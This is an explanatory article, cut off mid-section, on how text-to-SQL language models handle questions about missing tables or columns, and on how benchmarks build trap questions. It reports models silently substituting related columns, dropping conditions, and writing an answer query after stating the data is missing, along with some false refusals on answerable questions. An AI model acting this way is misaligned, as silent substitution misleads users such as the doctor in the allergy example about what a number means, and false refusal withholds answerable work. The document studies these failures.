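# How text-to-SQL models handle questions about tables and columns that do not exist

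## What text-to-SQL does, and what it means for a question to have no answer in the database

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. Most business databases use SQL (Structured Query Language), which most people who want data from them cannot write. A text-to-SQL system lets a sales manager or a doctor type a question, then translates it into SQL, runs the query and shows the result. Large language models now do the translating, and they do it fairly well when the database can answer the question.

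Some questions ask for data that the database does not hold. A colleague who knew the database would point this out. A model may do the same, but it may instead invent a column or use existing columns to answer a different question without saying so.

### Tables, queries and scores

A relational database keeps its data in tables, each with named columns and any number of rows, much like a spreadsheet. The list of tables, their columns and the links between them is the schema. Take a small online shop with this one:

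```
customers(customer_id, name, country, signup_date)
orders(order_id, customer_id, order_date, amount, status)
```

Each row of `customers` is one customer and each row of `orders` is one order. Both tables have a `customer_id` column, which links each order to the customer who placed it. The `amount` column holds the value of the order, and `status` holds a word such as "shipped" or "cancelled".

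Suppose the manager asks in October 2026 for the average order from French customers last month. A correct query is:

```
SELECT AVG(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE customers.country = 'France'
  AND orders.order_date >= '2026-09-01'
  AND orders.order_date < '2026-10-01'
```

SELECT names what to report, FROM and JOIN name the tables and how they connect, and WHERE names the conditions a row must meet.

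To write this query, a model has to match "order" to the `amount` column and "French" to a condition on `country`. Matching words to tables and columns is called schema linking. It is trivial for the shop's database but becomes hard in a large company. *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* (Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, 2024) describes a financial data warehouse inside Microsoft with 632 tables and more than 4,000 columns, many with abbreviated names that only specialists understand. Many systems therefore show the model only the part of the schema that looks relevant.

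Researchers' definitions of schema linking assume that an answer exists. *AttnLink* (2026) defines the task as finding all the tables and columns the correct query needs, with few extras, and assumes that the schema contains them. *DexterSQL* (2026) likewise aims to find the part of the schema "needed to answer" the question. *AttnLink* advises keeping a column when in doubt, because the model can seldom recover from losing one it needs, while a spare column does little harm. This is sensible when the needed column is somewhere in the schema, but when it is missing, a linker of this kind will presumably still pass along the nearest candidates.

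The usual measure of success is execution accuracy. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the share of questions for which the model's query and a human-written reference query return identical results. Comparing results makes sense because many different queries can correctly answer the same question. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that implementations differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results. But they all need a reference query, which doesn't exist for a question that has no answer in the database.

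### One question, four responses

Now the manager asks: "What was the average refund last month?" Neither table records refunds. A model could respond in at least four ways.

The model could decline and explain that the database holds orders and their status but no refund amounts. Declining to produce a query, with or without a reason, is called abstention. Giving a reason helps the user, since a manager who learns that refund amounts are missing can go to the accounts department instead. Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PRACTIQ*, criticize an older dataset for replies that amount to "Sorry, I can't answer this question using SQL", which leave the user with no idea what to ask next.

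It could write this:

```
SELECT AVG(refund_amount) FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-09-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01'
```

The name `refund_amount` is a phantom identifier: it is a plausible column name for a shop database, but this database has no such column. When the query runs, the database looks up the name in its catalog (its machine-readable record of the schema), does not find it and returns an error, so the manager does not get a wrong figure.

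It could write this instead, and present the result as the average refund:

```
SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders
WHERE status = 'cancelled'
  AND order_date >= '2026-09-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01'
```

Every name in this query exists in the database, so the query runs and returns a number. But the model has made a substitution, replacing the missing item with something else and answering a different question. The average value of cancelled orders can differ from the average refund for several reasons. A customer who cancels before paying gets no refund. A customer who returns one item out of three gets a partial refund on an order whose status may never have changed. And `order_date` is the day the order was placed, so the query misses a September refund on an August order. The figure may be too high or too low, and the manager can't tell from her screen that anything is wrong. *Developing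 and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "deceptive failures" for the wider class of queries that run without error but miss what the user meant.

Finally, it could run the same query and add a sentence explaining that the database has no refund amounts, so the result is the average value of orders placed last month and since cancelled. The manager can then decide whether that figure will do, whereas the silent substitution misleads her. The SQL is identical in both cases, so a grader that checks only the SQL cannot tell them apart.

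### A definition of "unanswerable"

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the set of queries that correctly answer a question, building on an earlier definition by Floratou and colleagues. Let q be the question, D the database, and K any background knowledge that comes with them, such as a university's rule that "senior students" are those with more than 90 credits. Let S be the set of all valid queries on D. Then f(q, D, K) is the set of queries in S that correctly answer q, given K.

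- The question is unanswerable if the subset is empty: f(q, D, K) = ∅.
- The question is ambiguous if the subset holds two or more non-equivalent queries: |f(q, D, K)| ≥ 2.

Two queries are non-equivalent if they would return different results for some possible state of the database. A question is therefore not ambiguous just because the conditions in its query can be written in a different order.

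The refund question fits the first case, and the definition also distinguishes the two bad responses to it. The query with `refund_amount` is not in S, because it is not valid on this database. The query on cancelled orders is in S but not in f(q, D, K). A validity check will therefore catch the phantom identifier but not the substitution.

Whether a question has an answer depends on the background knowledge K as well as on the database and the question's wording. Suppose the shop had a written rule that it refunds every cancelled order in full, on the day of the order, and refunds nothing else. With that rule in K, the query on cancelled orders would be correct and the question answerable. A model that silently averages cancelled orders is acting as if K contained such a rule.

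This definition is hard to apply, partly because people must judge whether a query would "correctly answer" a question. Floratou and colleagues asked two people to mark the ambiguous questions in KaggleDBQA, a benchmark of 272 questions, and the two agreed on only about 62% of them. Even "last month" could mean the previous calendar month or the past thirty days. People would probably agree more often on whether a column is missing, but the experiment tested only ambiguity.

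It is also hard to prove that no correct query exists. However many attempts fail, a later one may succeed and show that the question was answerable, so in practice "unanswerable" means that nobody has found a query that works. Sullutrone and colleagues concede that formal proof is infeasible. They had several language models try to write a correct query for each question and kept the question as unanswerable only if all of them failed.

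### Four kinds of absence

People say something "isn't in the database" in at least four situations, and the right response is not the same in all of them.

The simplest case is a missing table or column, as with refunds. The missing data may be what the user wants reported or what she wants to filter by. Dong and colleagues give an example of each: the nickname of an Olympic wrestler, in a table with no nicknames, and the team in a Cornish league that comes from a town known for tin mining, in a table that records only the towns' names. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) call such questions "infeasible" in *TrustSQL*. One of their examples is a question about the average attendance capacity of shows, where the table of shows has no such column. Sometimes a column has a suitable name but the wrong meaning. Floratou and colleagues imagine a table of singers with a cause of death and a `year`,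 where `year` is when the singer's first album came out. Asked how many singers died of covid in 2021, a model will probably filter on `year = 2021`, even though the table doesn't record the year of death.

A missing link between tables is harder to notice because each noun in the question still matches a table. Say the shop adds a table `campaigns(campaign_id, name, start_date)` and the manager asks which campaign brought in the most orders. The database stores both campaigns and orders, but no column connects an order to a campaign. The university database that Sullutrone and colleagues use has the same gap. It lists teachers and courses but does not record who teaches what, so "List the professors for the course 'database'" has no answer. Both tables have a `department` column, and a query that joined them on it would run, but it would list every teacher in the course's department, which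 is another substitution.

Under the definition above, a question is still answerable when only a value is missing. The manager asks for last month's orders from Iceland, and the shop has no Icelandic customers. The `country` column exists, so the correct query returns no rows, and the answer is "none". A model that declined would be making a false refusal, which means abstaining on a question that the database can answer. Dong and colleagues instead count a question with a nonexistent filter value as unanswerable. In their example, someone asks for the home ground of the New York Yankees, in a table of teams without the Yankees. That person learns little from an empty result, but the query is correct, and a sentence explaining the result would fix the problem. An empty result can also come from an ordinary SQL error, such as filtering on "Iceland" when the column holds "IS".

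In the fourth situation, the question uses a term with no agreed definition. "Who are our loyal customers?" could mean those with the most orders, the highest spending or the earliest sign-up date. The shop's database has the data for all three readings, and each gives a different valid query. The question is therefore ambiguous, and the model should ask which reading the manager means.

Undefined terms need to be distinguished carefully from missing columns, because substituting a different column is easy to excuse as interpreting a term. Dong and colleagues classify "underage patients" as ambiguous because the table has an age column and lacks only the cut-off, whereas "known for its tin mining" is unanswerable because there is no column to which a cut-off could apply. Refunds are also unanswerable by this test, because choosing a definition of "refund" does not supply the amounts paid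 back, which are missing from the table.

Some taxonomies classify unanswerable questions differently from others. Sullutrone and colleagues count a request for letter grades as unanswerable when the database has only numerical grades and nobody has supplied the conversion, even though no column is missing. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates a missing table, column or relation from a "semantic gap", where a concept in the question cannot be mapped to anything in the schema. Rates of "unanswerable" questions from two benchmarks may therefore cover different kinds of question.

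### What Spider and BIRD measure

Two benchmarks have shaped most text-to-SQL research. For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 11 students wrote 10,181 questions with matching queries over 200 databases. BIRD (Li and colleagues) has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 larger and messier databases.

Spider and BIRD were both built to contain answerable questions. The students who created Spider wrote each question together with its query while looking at the schema. They avoided questions that needed outside knowledge or were vague, such as one asking for "the most popular class", since popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. For BIRD, experts ran every reference query, and where the result was NULL (SQL's marker for no value), they changed the question's conditions until the query returned a valid result. This process excludes questions whose answers are missing values,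 as well as questions about missing columns.

Scores on BIRD have risen since 2023, when GPT-4 reached 54.89%, against 92.96% for humans. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a top leaderboard score of 82% in August 2026 and scores in the mid-80s for the best general-purpose models. These figures need some caution because *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports annotation errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a small version of the benchmark.

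Correcting the labels would still not show how a model handles the refund question. When every question in a benchmark is answerable, execution accuracy gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong query, so a model loses nothing by always guessing. Two models with equal scores on BIRD could respond to the manager in opposite ways. To measure this difference, researchers have built separate datasets of trap questions, which ask for a table, column or link that the schema lacks. General benchmarks have been slower to include such questions. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) leaves unanswerable questions to future work, though it calls them "highly relevant" where factual accuracy is paramount.

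## How trap questions are built and checked

A trap question asks for something the schema doesn't contain. Researchers can create one by rewording an answerable question to ask for something the database lacks, removing a table or column that an answerable question needs, or writing a new question about a column that never existed. Someone then has to check that the question has no answer. If it does have one, a model that finds the correct query gets the same mark as a model that makes one up.

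Early datasets mostly created trap questions by removing columns. TriageSQL (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into five types: small talk, ambiguous questions, questions that lack the needed data, questions that SQL cannot answer, and answerable questions. *Know What I Don't Know* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides ambiguous and unanswerable questions more finely. According to Lee and colleagues, both works create missing-data questions by deleting or altering existing columns, and both focus on detecting the problem without going on to write SQL. Dong and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists missing columns, but not missing links between tables, among the cases that Wang and colleagues cover.

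Spotting a bad question is useful, but the shop manager uses a system that writes queries. Later datasets test such systems with trap questions made in more deliberate ways.

### Rewording the question

Lin and colleagues start from answerable questions in Spider and BIRD. They give GPT-5.1 the schema, the question and its reference query, and ask it to rewrite the question so that it has exactly one flaw of a given type but still sounds natural. The model may return no rewrite if it can't find a good one. One of their nine flaw types is the "question-schema contradiction", in which the new question needs something that the schema lacks or rules out.

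In one item, the trap question asks for an actor's email address. The database has tables of characters and actors, so a query can find the right actor, but neither the actor table nor any related table has an email column. The original question stays in the benchmark as a control. Both questions come with the same schema, so in principle a model that answers the control and declines the trap has detected the missing column. The benchmark has 200 such pairs, 156 from Spider and 44 from BIRD.

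### Withholding part of the schema

Another 200 pairs in PremiseSQL keep the question word for word and change the schema. Lin and colleagues delete 30% of the part of the schema that the correct query needs before showing the schema to the model. One of these questions, "List the powers of Hunter Zolomon", asks for a comic-book character's superpowers, which the full database can supply. After the deletion, the model has no way to identify Hunter Zolomon and no table that connects characters with powers.

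Something similar happens in a real system when schema linking drops a column that the query needs. The data exists, but the column is missing from the schema given to the model. The reply should therefore differ slightly from the one about refunds. "I can't find this in the schema I was given" would be accurate, while "the database does not record this" would be false and would send the user to look for the data elsewhere. A model given only the reduced schema cannot distinguish a dropped column from one that never existed.

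### Imagining a column and asking for it

For TrustSQL, Lee and colleagues wanted more control over difficulty than random deletion gives. They imagined columns that a database might have had, which they call hypothetical columns, and wrote questions by hand as if those columns existed. Their examples for a Spider database about orchestras show three degrees of closeness to the real schema:

- A "surface" column looks like a real one. "What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows?" needs a capacity column, and the table of shows has only `attendance`.
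- A "related" column would fit naturally into the database. "Which orchestra has the most members?" needs a member count for each orchestra.
- An "unrelated" column comes from some other database. "What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own?" treats the table of conductors as if it listed their aircraft.

TrustSQL contains 1,465 questions of this sort (the sum of the counts for its four sources), split almost evenly between the three kinds. They cover flights, university courses and hospital records as well as Spider's mixed databases. The authors then used GPT-4 to check repeatedly that the databases could not answer any of their infeasible questions. They put all of these questions in the test set and none in the training set, because a deployed system also receives such requests without warning.

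### Editing the schema by program

Dong and colleagues automate more of the work. They argue that users often don't know what a database contains, so it is more natural to change the database than the question. For PRACTIQ, a program parses the reference query of an answerable Spider question and lists the columns and values the query uses. It picks one, and a language model edits the schema so that the question no longer has a single clear answer.

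One worked example is "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" The model makes this question ambiguous by replacing the table's original `Capacity` column with standing capacity and seating capacity. To make a question unanswerable, the edit has to leave no suitable column. PRACTIQ has 482 questions with a "nonexistent SELECT column", like the wrestler's nickname, and 236 with a "nonexistent WHERE column", like the town's tin mining. Another 213 need a link that the database lacks.

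The program then builds a short conversation around each question. The assistant explains the problem, the user responds, and the assistant writes a query that the edited database can run. Dong and colleagues generate that final query by altering the original one in code, and throw the example out if the query fails. A working final query doesn't show that the opening question was unanswerable, so they also ask a language model whether each question and schema fit the intended category, and keep only those that pass.

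Four SQL experts checked a sample of 20 questions from each category. They agreed with the label for 95% of the questions in each missing-column category and for all the questions with a missing link. With only 20 questions, 95% means about one disagreement, so the true error rate could be much higher or lower. When the experts had to choose among all nine categories, they sometimes marked a missing filter column as a missing reported column. This confusion doesn't matter here, because the right response to both is to say that the column doesn't exist.

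### Generating questions from the database alone

The methods behind PremiseSQL and PRACTIQ need an existing question with a reference query. Sullutrone and colleagues' method needs only a database, so in principle a company could use it to build trap questions for its own schema. For ABISS, they use three open models of roughly 120 billion parameters each, from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Qwen family. Each model receives the schema, five sample rows from every table, the definition of one category of question with examples, and a style (formal, colloquial or interrogative). It returns a question and, if the question is meant to be unanswerable, an explanation of what is missing.

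Another of their examples from the university database is "List the administrative staff in the engineering department", which has no answer because no table or column refers to staff. The request still partly matches the database, because the tables of teachers and students have a `department` column. The same pipeline also generates answerable questions as controls, but these are not paired with the unanswerable ones.

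Sullutrone and colleagues applied the method to 11 databases each from BIRD and Spider and ended up with 7,145 questions. Unanswerable questions were the largest group.

### What real users ask

For all of these datasets, researchers or language models imagined what a user might ask. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work on KaggleDBQA that found a large share of real users' questions are unanswerable. They add that dataset builders often leave such questions out because handling them takes more than writing a SQL query.

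Some datasets involve people with something to ask. In CoSQL, from 2019, one person plays the user and another plays the system. Sullutrone and colleagues call this method expensive and hard to scale. It produced about 3,000 dialogues, but Dong and colleagues count only about 190 unanswerable questions among them. SEDE contains raw queries written by users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Lee and colleagues considered SEDE for TrustSQL but rejected it because the queries were too inconsistent and came without a database to run them on.

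EHRSQL, a 2022 benchmark on hospital records, comes closer to what is needed because it is based on questions from hospital staff. Lee and colleagues took TrustSQL's answerable hospital questions from EHRSQL, but they wrote the 561 hospital questions about missing columns themselves. So even the hospital part of TrustSQL doesn't show which missing columns hospital staff ask for.

The mix of questions in these datasets is also a poor guide to how often real users ask for missing data. Half of TrustSQL's test questions are infeasible because Lee and colleagues chose that proportion. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that flaws built from a taxonomy may not capture the mistakes users naturally make.

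### Why absence is hard to certify

Nobody can try every possible query, and a value that seems to be missing may be derivable from columns that do exist.

One of PremiseSQL's control questions shows how easily this happens. It asks "What is the most common first name?", and the database has a `person_name` column for full names but no column for first names. A query can cut each name at the first space and count the results. Lin and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 did exactly this, while DeepSeek V3.2 declined because it found no first-name column. Had a dataset builder reasoned as DeepSeek did, the question would have gone in as a trap and Opus would have lost marks for a sensible query. (The query is only roughly right, since some names put the family name first.)

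A question about a hypothetical column may also turn out to be answerable. If a database has no column for member count, a query can still answer "Which orchestra has the most members?" by counting the musicians, provided some table lists them. A builder therefore has to check the whole schema, including combinations of tables, and not just confirm that no column is called `members`. This is manageable for the orchestra database, which has 4 tables and 23 columns, but it would be much harder for a data warehouse with thousands of columns.

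A related column may also be an acceptable substitute for the missing one. For the question about attendance capacity, a system that Lee and colleagues tested returned the average of the `attendance` column, 1,326.4. They count this as an error, which is correct on a literal reading, because a hall with 2,000 seats may draw a crowd of 800. But "attendance capacity" is an odd phrase, and a reader might reasonably guess that the person asking wanted attendance.

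In other items, the related columns are an even closer match. One PremiseSQL question is about a user's yearly average number of "impactful reviews". Lin and colleagues label it a semantic gap because the database has related indicators but no unique rule for choosing among them. This nearly fits the definition of an ambiguous question. A model that picked one indicator and explained its choice would arguably have done what the user needed, although the benchmark's expected response is to abstain.

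### Having models try to answer

Sullutrone and colleagues keep a question as unanswerable only if all three of their models fail to answer it. A model's query counts as an answer only if it runs without error, returns at least one row, and then wins a vote among the models on whether it answers the question.

This check removed 39.6% of the questions that reached it, more than any of the other nine checks in the pipeline. The same three models had already voted on whether each question fitted its category, and that vote removed only 7.9% of questions across all types. So the models often accepted a question as unanswerable and later accepted an answer to it. Asking a model to produce an answer looks like a much stronger test than asking it whether an answer exists, which is what the final filter in PRACTIQ does.

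The test can still go wrong in both directions. On the refund question, for example, if one model averaged the cancelled orders and the others voted that this was close enough, the question would be dropped from the dataset even though it is a good trap. If this happens often, the remaining questions are mostly those with no similar column for a model to use instead, and the benchmark will understate how often models make substitutions. Nobody has reported how many of the 39.6% were answerable and how many were removed by a lenient vote.

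An answerable question could also be labeled unanswerable. A query has to return at least one row to count as an answer, so a question whose true answer is "none" could pass as unanswerable unless another check caught it. A stronger model might also find queries that these three missed. Sullutrone and colleagues did not study whether a larger or different group of models would change the result.

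They also had two experts review four questions from each of 13 subcategories in the BIRD-based set. The experts judged the category correct 92.3% of the time, but accepted only 78.1% of the explanations of why a question has no answer. Only four subcategories are unanswerable, so the second figure comes from 16 questions, or 32 judgements if each expert rated every one, and only 8 of the 16 concern missing tables, columns or links. The sample is small, but an error rate of about one in five would be a problem for anyone who uses these explanations to grade what a model tells the user.

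### What human reviewers threw out

PremiseSQL went through a stricter human review. GPT-5.1 produced 15,192 candidate questions for eight of the nine flaw types. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed them first. In their published instructions, Lin and colleagues told it to look for problems before deciding and to fail anything borderline. People then reviewed the questions that passed.

| Flaw type | Candidates | Passed Gemini's review | Passed human review | In the benchmark |
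|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-schema contradiction | 1,108 | 933 | 350 | 200 |
| Semantic gap | 1,108 | 737 | 204 | 200 |
| All eight filtered types | 15,192 | 6,408 | 2,248 | 1,600 |
| Withheld schema | none | none | none | 200 |

For question-schema contradictions, the category that includes the actor's email address example, Gemini approved 84% of the candidates. Human reviewers then rejected more than 60% of those, so relying on Gemini's review alone would have left mostly questions that people considered unfit. Lin and colleagues do not give the reasons for the rejections, and a reviewer could reject a question for clumsy wording or for having two flaws, as well as for being answerable.

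The reviewers may have been less strict than the overall figures suggest. In two of the other categories, exactly 200 questions passed, the number the benchmark needed, so the reviewers may have stopped once they had enough.

Lin and colleagues built the withheld-schema questions separately, by deleting part of the schema, and did not put them through either review. This is a weakness because another query may still work after something the reference query uses is deleted. Suppose the shop kept each customer's country in `customers` and also in a table of delivery addresses. Deleting `customers.country` would break the reference query for French customers, but a model could use the delivery address and get nearly the same answer. Some of the 200 questions may still be answerable in this way, and a model that answers them would be marked down for it. The test that Sullutrone and colleagues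 use could have been applied to check for this.

### Wording that gives the trap away

Even a question that has no answer can be a poor test. A model might detect the trap from the question's wording, without checking the schema. Or it might have memorized the original database, including a column that the researchers have hidden. The risk of each problem depends on how the dataset's traps were made.

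| Dataset | Could wording reveal the trap? | Could a model remember the missing item? |
|---|---|---|
| PremiseSQL, reworded questions | Yes, the trap and its control differ in wording | No, the database never had it |
| PremiseSQL, withheld schema | No, the wording is identical | Yes |
| TrustSQL | Yes, above all for unrelated columns | No |
| PRACTIQ | Less likely, since the edits are mainly to the schema | Yes, where the edit removes a real column |
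| ABISS | Possibly, though the same models write the controls | No |

The question about Charles Dutoit's aircraft is the clearest example of a trap that is easy to detect. The database's topic, orchestras, is enough to suggest that something is wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that most questions about unrelated columns are unnatural, and they report them as a separate type so that results on these easy cases need not obscure results on the hard ones.

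Differences in writing style can be a subtler clue, which a model could pick up on without looking at the columns. In PremiseSQL, GPT-5.1 wrote the reworded traps, while the controls are the original questions from Spider and BIRD. In two parts of TrustSQL, which cover flights and university courses, GPT-4 paraphrased the answerable questions, while the authors wrote the questions about missing columns by hand. ABISS guards against this better because the same three models write both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, in the same three styles.

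A direct test would be to show a model the questions without any schema and ask it to pick out the traps. If it did better than chance, the wording would contain clues about which questions are traps. Neither PremiseSQL nor ABISS reports such a test.

PremiseSQL offers some indirect evidence that wording helps models recognize flawed questions. When the prompt warned that a question might contain errors, 16 models on average recognized 92.3% of the question-schema contradictions but only 58.6% of the withheld-schema flaws, where wording cannot help. Lin and colleagues conclude that models notice a flaw mainly when it is overt. The gap doesn't establish that wording helps, however, because the two sets differ in other ways. Most of the contradictions come from Spider, while most of the withheld-schema questions come from the harder BIRD. People also reviewed only the contradictions, so some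 of the "missed" flaws in the other set may be questions that the remaining schema could answer.

### Columns a model may remember

All four datasets use databases from public benchmarks that have been available for years, so models may well have seen the schemas, questions and reference queries during training.

This matters most for withheld schemas. A model that has memorized the original database could answer a question about Hunter Zolomon's powers with a query that uses the real names of the deleted tables. The query would fail on the reduced schema, and a grader would record it as another phantom identifier, even though the model had recalled the names. On a company's private database, the model would have no names to recall, so it might invent one or report that the data is missing. The company could not tell from the benchmark result which to expect.

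Memorization can also distort results on the control questions. A model that has seen a control question with its reference query will probably answer it confidently, so the benchmark would show fewer false refusals than the model would make on an unfamiliar database.

Traps about columns that never existed are safer, since there is no email column for a model to remember. The model may still recall the query for the original question and return that, ignoring the change in wording.

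Researchers could check for recall by comparing the phantom identifiers in a model's queries with the deleted names. A match on an obvious name such as `email` would mean little, but repeated matches on unusual names would be hard to explain as guesses. This comparison is no longer possible with the original PremiseSQL responses. When Lin and colleagues later analysed the models' failures, they left out 4,801 responses to withheld-schema questions because they could not recover the reduced schemas the models had seen.

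Neither PremiseSQL nor ABISS includes an experiment that separates recall from invention, so neither shows how large the effect is. Researchers could measure it by renaming the tables and columns in a copy of each database and asking the same questions again, or by building traps on a private database that no model was trained on.

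## What models write instead of admitting the gap

When a question requires a column that doesn't exist, a model can invent a column name, use a different column or leave the condition out. It can also say that the column is missing but write a query anyway. Only an invented name reliably causes an error, while the other queries usually return a result.

### Four forms of failure

When a model invents a table or column name, such as `refund_amount`, the rest of the query is often sensible. The model generates a suitable query structure and inserts a plausible name where the schema has no match.

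The database also rejects a query that attaches a real column to the wrong table. *Before Generation, Align it!* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a trading card database. The question is which language a set of cards was translated into, and the faulty query looks for `language` in `sets`, although the column belongs to `set_translations`. The database holds the answer, and a correct query would reach it by joining the two tables. A user therefore can't tell from an "unknown column" error whether the data is missing or the model looked in the wrong table.

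A model can substitute only when the schema has a column similar to the missing one, as when it averages cancelled orders to answer the refund question. The more similar the column is, the more convincing the wrong figure will be.

A model can also drop a condition that it cannot meet. Suppose a shop manager asks for the average value of last month's gift-wrapped orders, but the database doesn't record gift wrapping. The model writes a query that averages all of last month's orders. Every table and column in the query exists and the dates are right, so a colleague would notice the missing condition only by comparing the query with the question.

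Finally, a model may name the gap and answer anyway. In PremiseSQL, a model returns its query in one field and its reasoning in another, so the two can disagree. Lin and colleagues describe a question that asks how many tweets people are likely to post next Wednesday. It requires a forecast rather than a missing column, but the model fails in the same way. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that the database holds only historical data and cannot answer the question. Its query then counted past Wednesday tweets and labelled the result `likely_tweets`. If an application runs the query and shows only the result, the user sees a number under that heading without the caveat.

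Models fairly often identify the flaw in a question correctly and still answer it. Lin and colleagues found this in 4,279, or about 12%, of the 36,684 failures on which two graders agreed. That count covers all of their flaw types, not just missing data.

### Counting serious allergies

One of PremiseSQL's semantic-gap questions, "How many serious allergies does Mrs. Saundra Monahan have?", shows how three models can treat the same missing information. The allergies table has a code and a description for each allergy, but not its severity.

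Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the question answerable and searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe". Suppose Mrs. Monahan has three recorded allergies, described as "allergy to nuts", "allergy to bee stings" and "allergy to mould". The query would return zero. A doctor could easily read that as "no serious allergies", when nobody has recorded how serious they are. The keyword search has some basis, since some descriptions might mention severity, but it treats an allergy as mild whenever those words are missing.

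GPT-5.4 wrote that the table has no severity field, then counted all of her recorded allergies as the closest interpretation, which would give three in this example. This response combines two of the failures above, because it drops the condition "serious" and gives a number despite stating that the field is missing. The number is harmless if the doctor also sees the explanation. Without the explanation, the doctor could read it as three serious allergies, which is as unfounded as a count of zero.

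ChatGLM-5.1 wrote no query and explained that the number of serious allergies cannot be determined without a severity field, which is the response Lin and colleagues want. A doctor might find it more useful to get a list of the recorded allergies with a note that the database doesn't rate their severity, but a model can offer that only after detecting that the field is missing.

### What 8,000 failures have in common

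Lin and colleagues studied what models do to make a flawed question look answerable. They sampled 8,000 failed responses, 500 from each of 16 models, split equally between questions based on Spider and on BIRD. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each response with whichever of four mechanisms applied, and a label counted only if both gave it.

- Assumption injection means that the response adds something that neither the question nor the schema supports, such as a threshold, a stand-in column or a meaning for an undefined term. Sonnet's keyword search for "serious" is an example.
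- Context or evidence misuse means that the response draws a wrong conclusion about what is available. It may treat a few sample rows as the whole database, or deny the existence of a column that the model was shown.
- Contradiction reinterpretation means that the response changes two incompatible requirements so that a query can satisfy them, for example by replacing AND with OR.
- Explicit constraint omission means that the response drops a complete requirement and puts nothing in its place, like the query that ignores gift wrapping.

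Assumption injection is the most common failure in the sample. It is even more common in the two flaw types closest to missing data, which are question-schema contradictions (such as the request for an actor's email address) and semantic gaps (such as the question about serious allergies).

| Mechanism | All 8,000 failures | Question-schema contradictions (355) | Semantic gaps (926) |
|---|---|---|---|
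| Assumption injection | 72.6% | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Context or evidence misuse | 10.8% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Contradiction reinterpretation | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit constraint omission | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because a response can have several labels or none. In the whole sample, 16.3% of responses had no label that both models agreed on.

All 8,000 failures come from questions that asked for something the database never had, with none of the schema withheld from the model. The figures may not hold when schema linking has dropped a column that exists.

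The figures also don't show how many of the queries would run. Assumption injection covers any unsupported addition, such as an invented relationship between tables, so it presumably includes both phantom identifiers and substitutions. Lin and colleagues don't count the two separately, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone reading the result.

Dropped conditions are probably more common than the table suggests. The rules for explicit constraint omission exclude vague evaluative terms, so dropping "serious" probably wouldn't count. The sample also leaves out responses that correctly identified the flaw and then answered, so it would not include GPT-5.4's count of all allergies. Recorded omissions are most frequent among question-schema contradictions, at 4.5%, or 16 responses.

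The wording of the prompt changes the mix of failures. When the prompt only asked for SQL, assumption injection accounted for 81.0% of failures and evidence misuse for 1.5%. When it asserted that the question was flawed, assumption injection fell to 31.1% and evidence misuse rose to 58.1%. Part of the reason is that Lin and colleagues also count declining for the wrong reason as a failure, and a model told to expect a flaw may report one that isn't there.

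Even without the stronger prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 misused evidence on one of PremiseSQL's control questions, "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" It declined to answer because Roma did not appear in the city table, but it had seen only sample rows from that table, and the schema had everything needed to write the query. This kind of misuse becomes common under the stronger prompt, though here it led to a false refusal.

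All of these percentages are shares of failures, so a model can fail much less often than another and still have the same share of assumption injections. Language models assigned the labels. Two people checked 300 responses and agreed closely with the labels, but the checking screen preselected a verdict wherever the two labelling models agreed, which may have biased the checkers towards it.

### Guessing without a schema

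Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, also give a separate count of phantom identifiers, but from a very different test. They asked GPT-4o-mini 500 questions about TPC-H, a public benchmark database that models a supply-chain business in eight tables. In one condition, they gave the model the question without the schema.

The model wrote a query for every question, and 488 of the 500 queries failed to run. Of the 12 that ran, 11 returned the right result. Mishra and colleagues attribute these few successes to questions that happened to name a table.

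They then examined 50 of the failed queries by hand:

- 41 used a table or column name that didn't exist.
- 7 used a real column on the wrong table.
- 2 used syntax from another database system.

If those 50 are a random sample, the share of all failures that involve invented names could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. One invented name was `ORDERS_SUMMARY`, where the real table is `ORDERS`. Column names are even harder to guess. The date of an order is in `O_ORDERDATE`, so a query that uses the reasonable name `ORDERDATE` will fail.

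The 488 failures came from a test with no schema, so they don't measure how often a model invents a column when the schema shows that it doesn't exist. The reference queries for all 500 questions run on this database, so the data exists and the model lacks only the table and column names. It can request the schema or guess. With a trap question, the model has every available name, and the correct conclusion is that none of them fits.

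The experiment shows that how the model fails depends heavily on what is in its prompt. When Mishra and colleagues added a handwritten description of the schema, 475 of the 500 queries ran and 310 were correct. Of the rest, 25 failed with an error and 165 ran but returned a wrong result. Without the schema, only one query had run and returned a wrong result. With the real names in the prompt, the model was far more accurate, but most of its remaining mistakes no longer produced an error message.

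The same shift may well happen with trap questions. A model given the shop's columns would probably be less likely to invent `refund_amount` and more likely to use `amount`. But the experiment doesn't test this directly, because all of its questions were answerable.

### When invented names appear

An invented name might come from a misreading of the database that affects even simple queries, or it might appear only when the question becomes complicated. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (Moore, Verma and Dutt, 2026) looks at both possibilities by breaking questions into steps.

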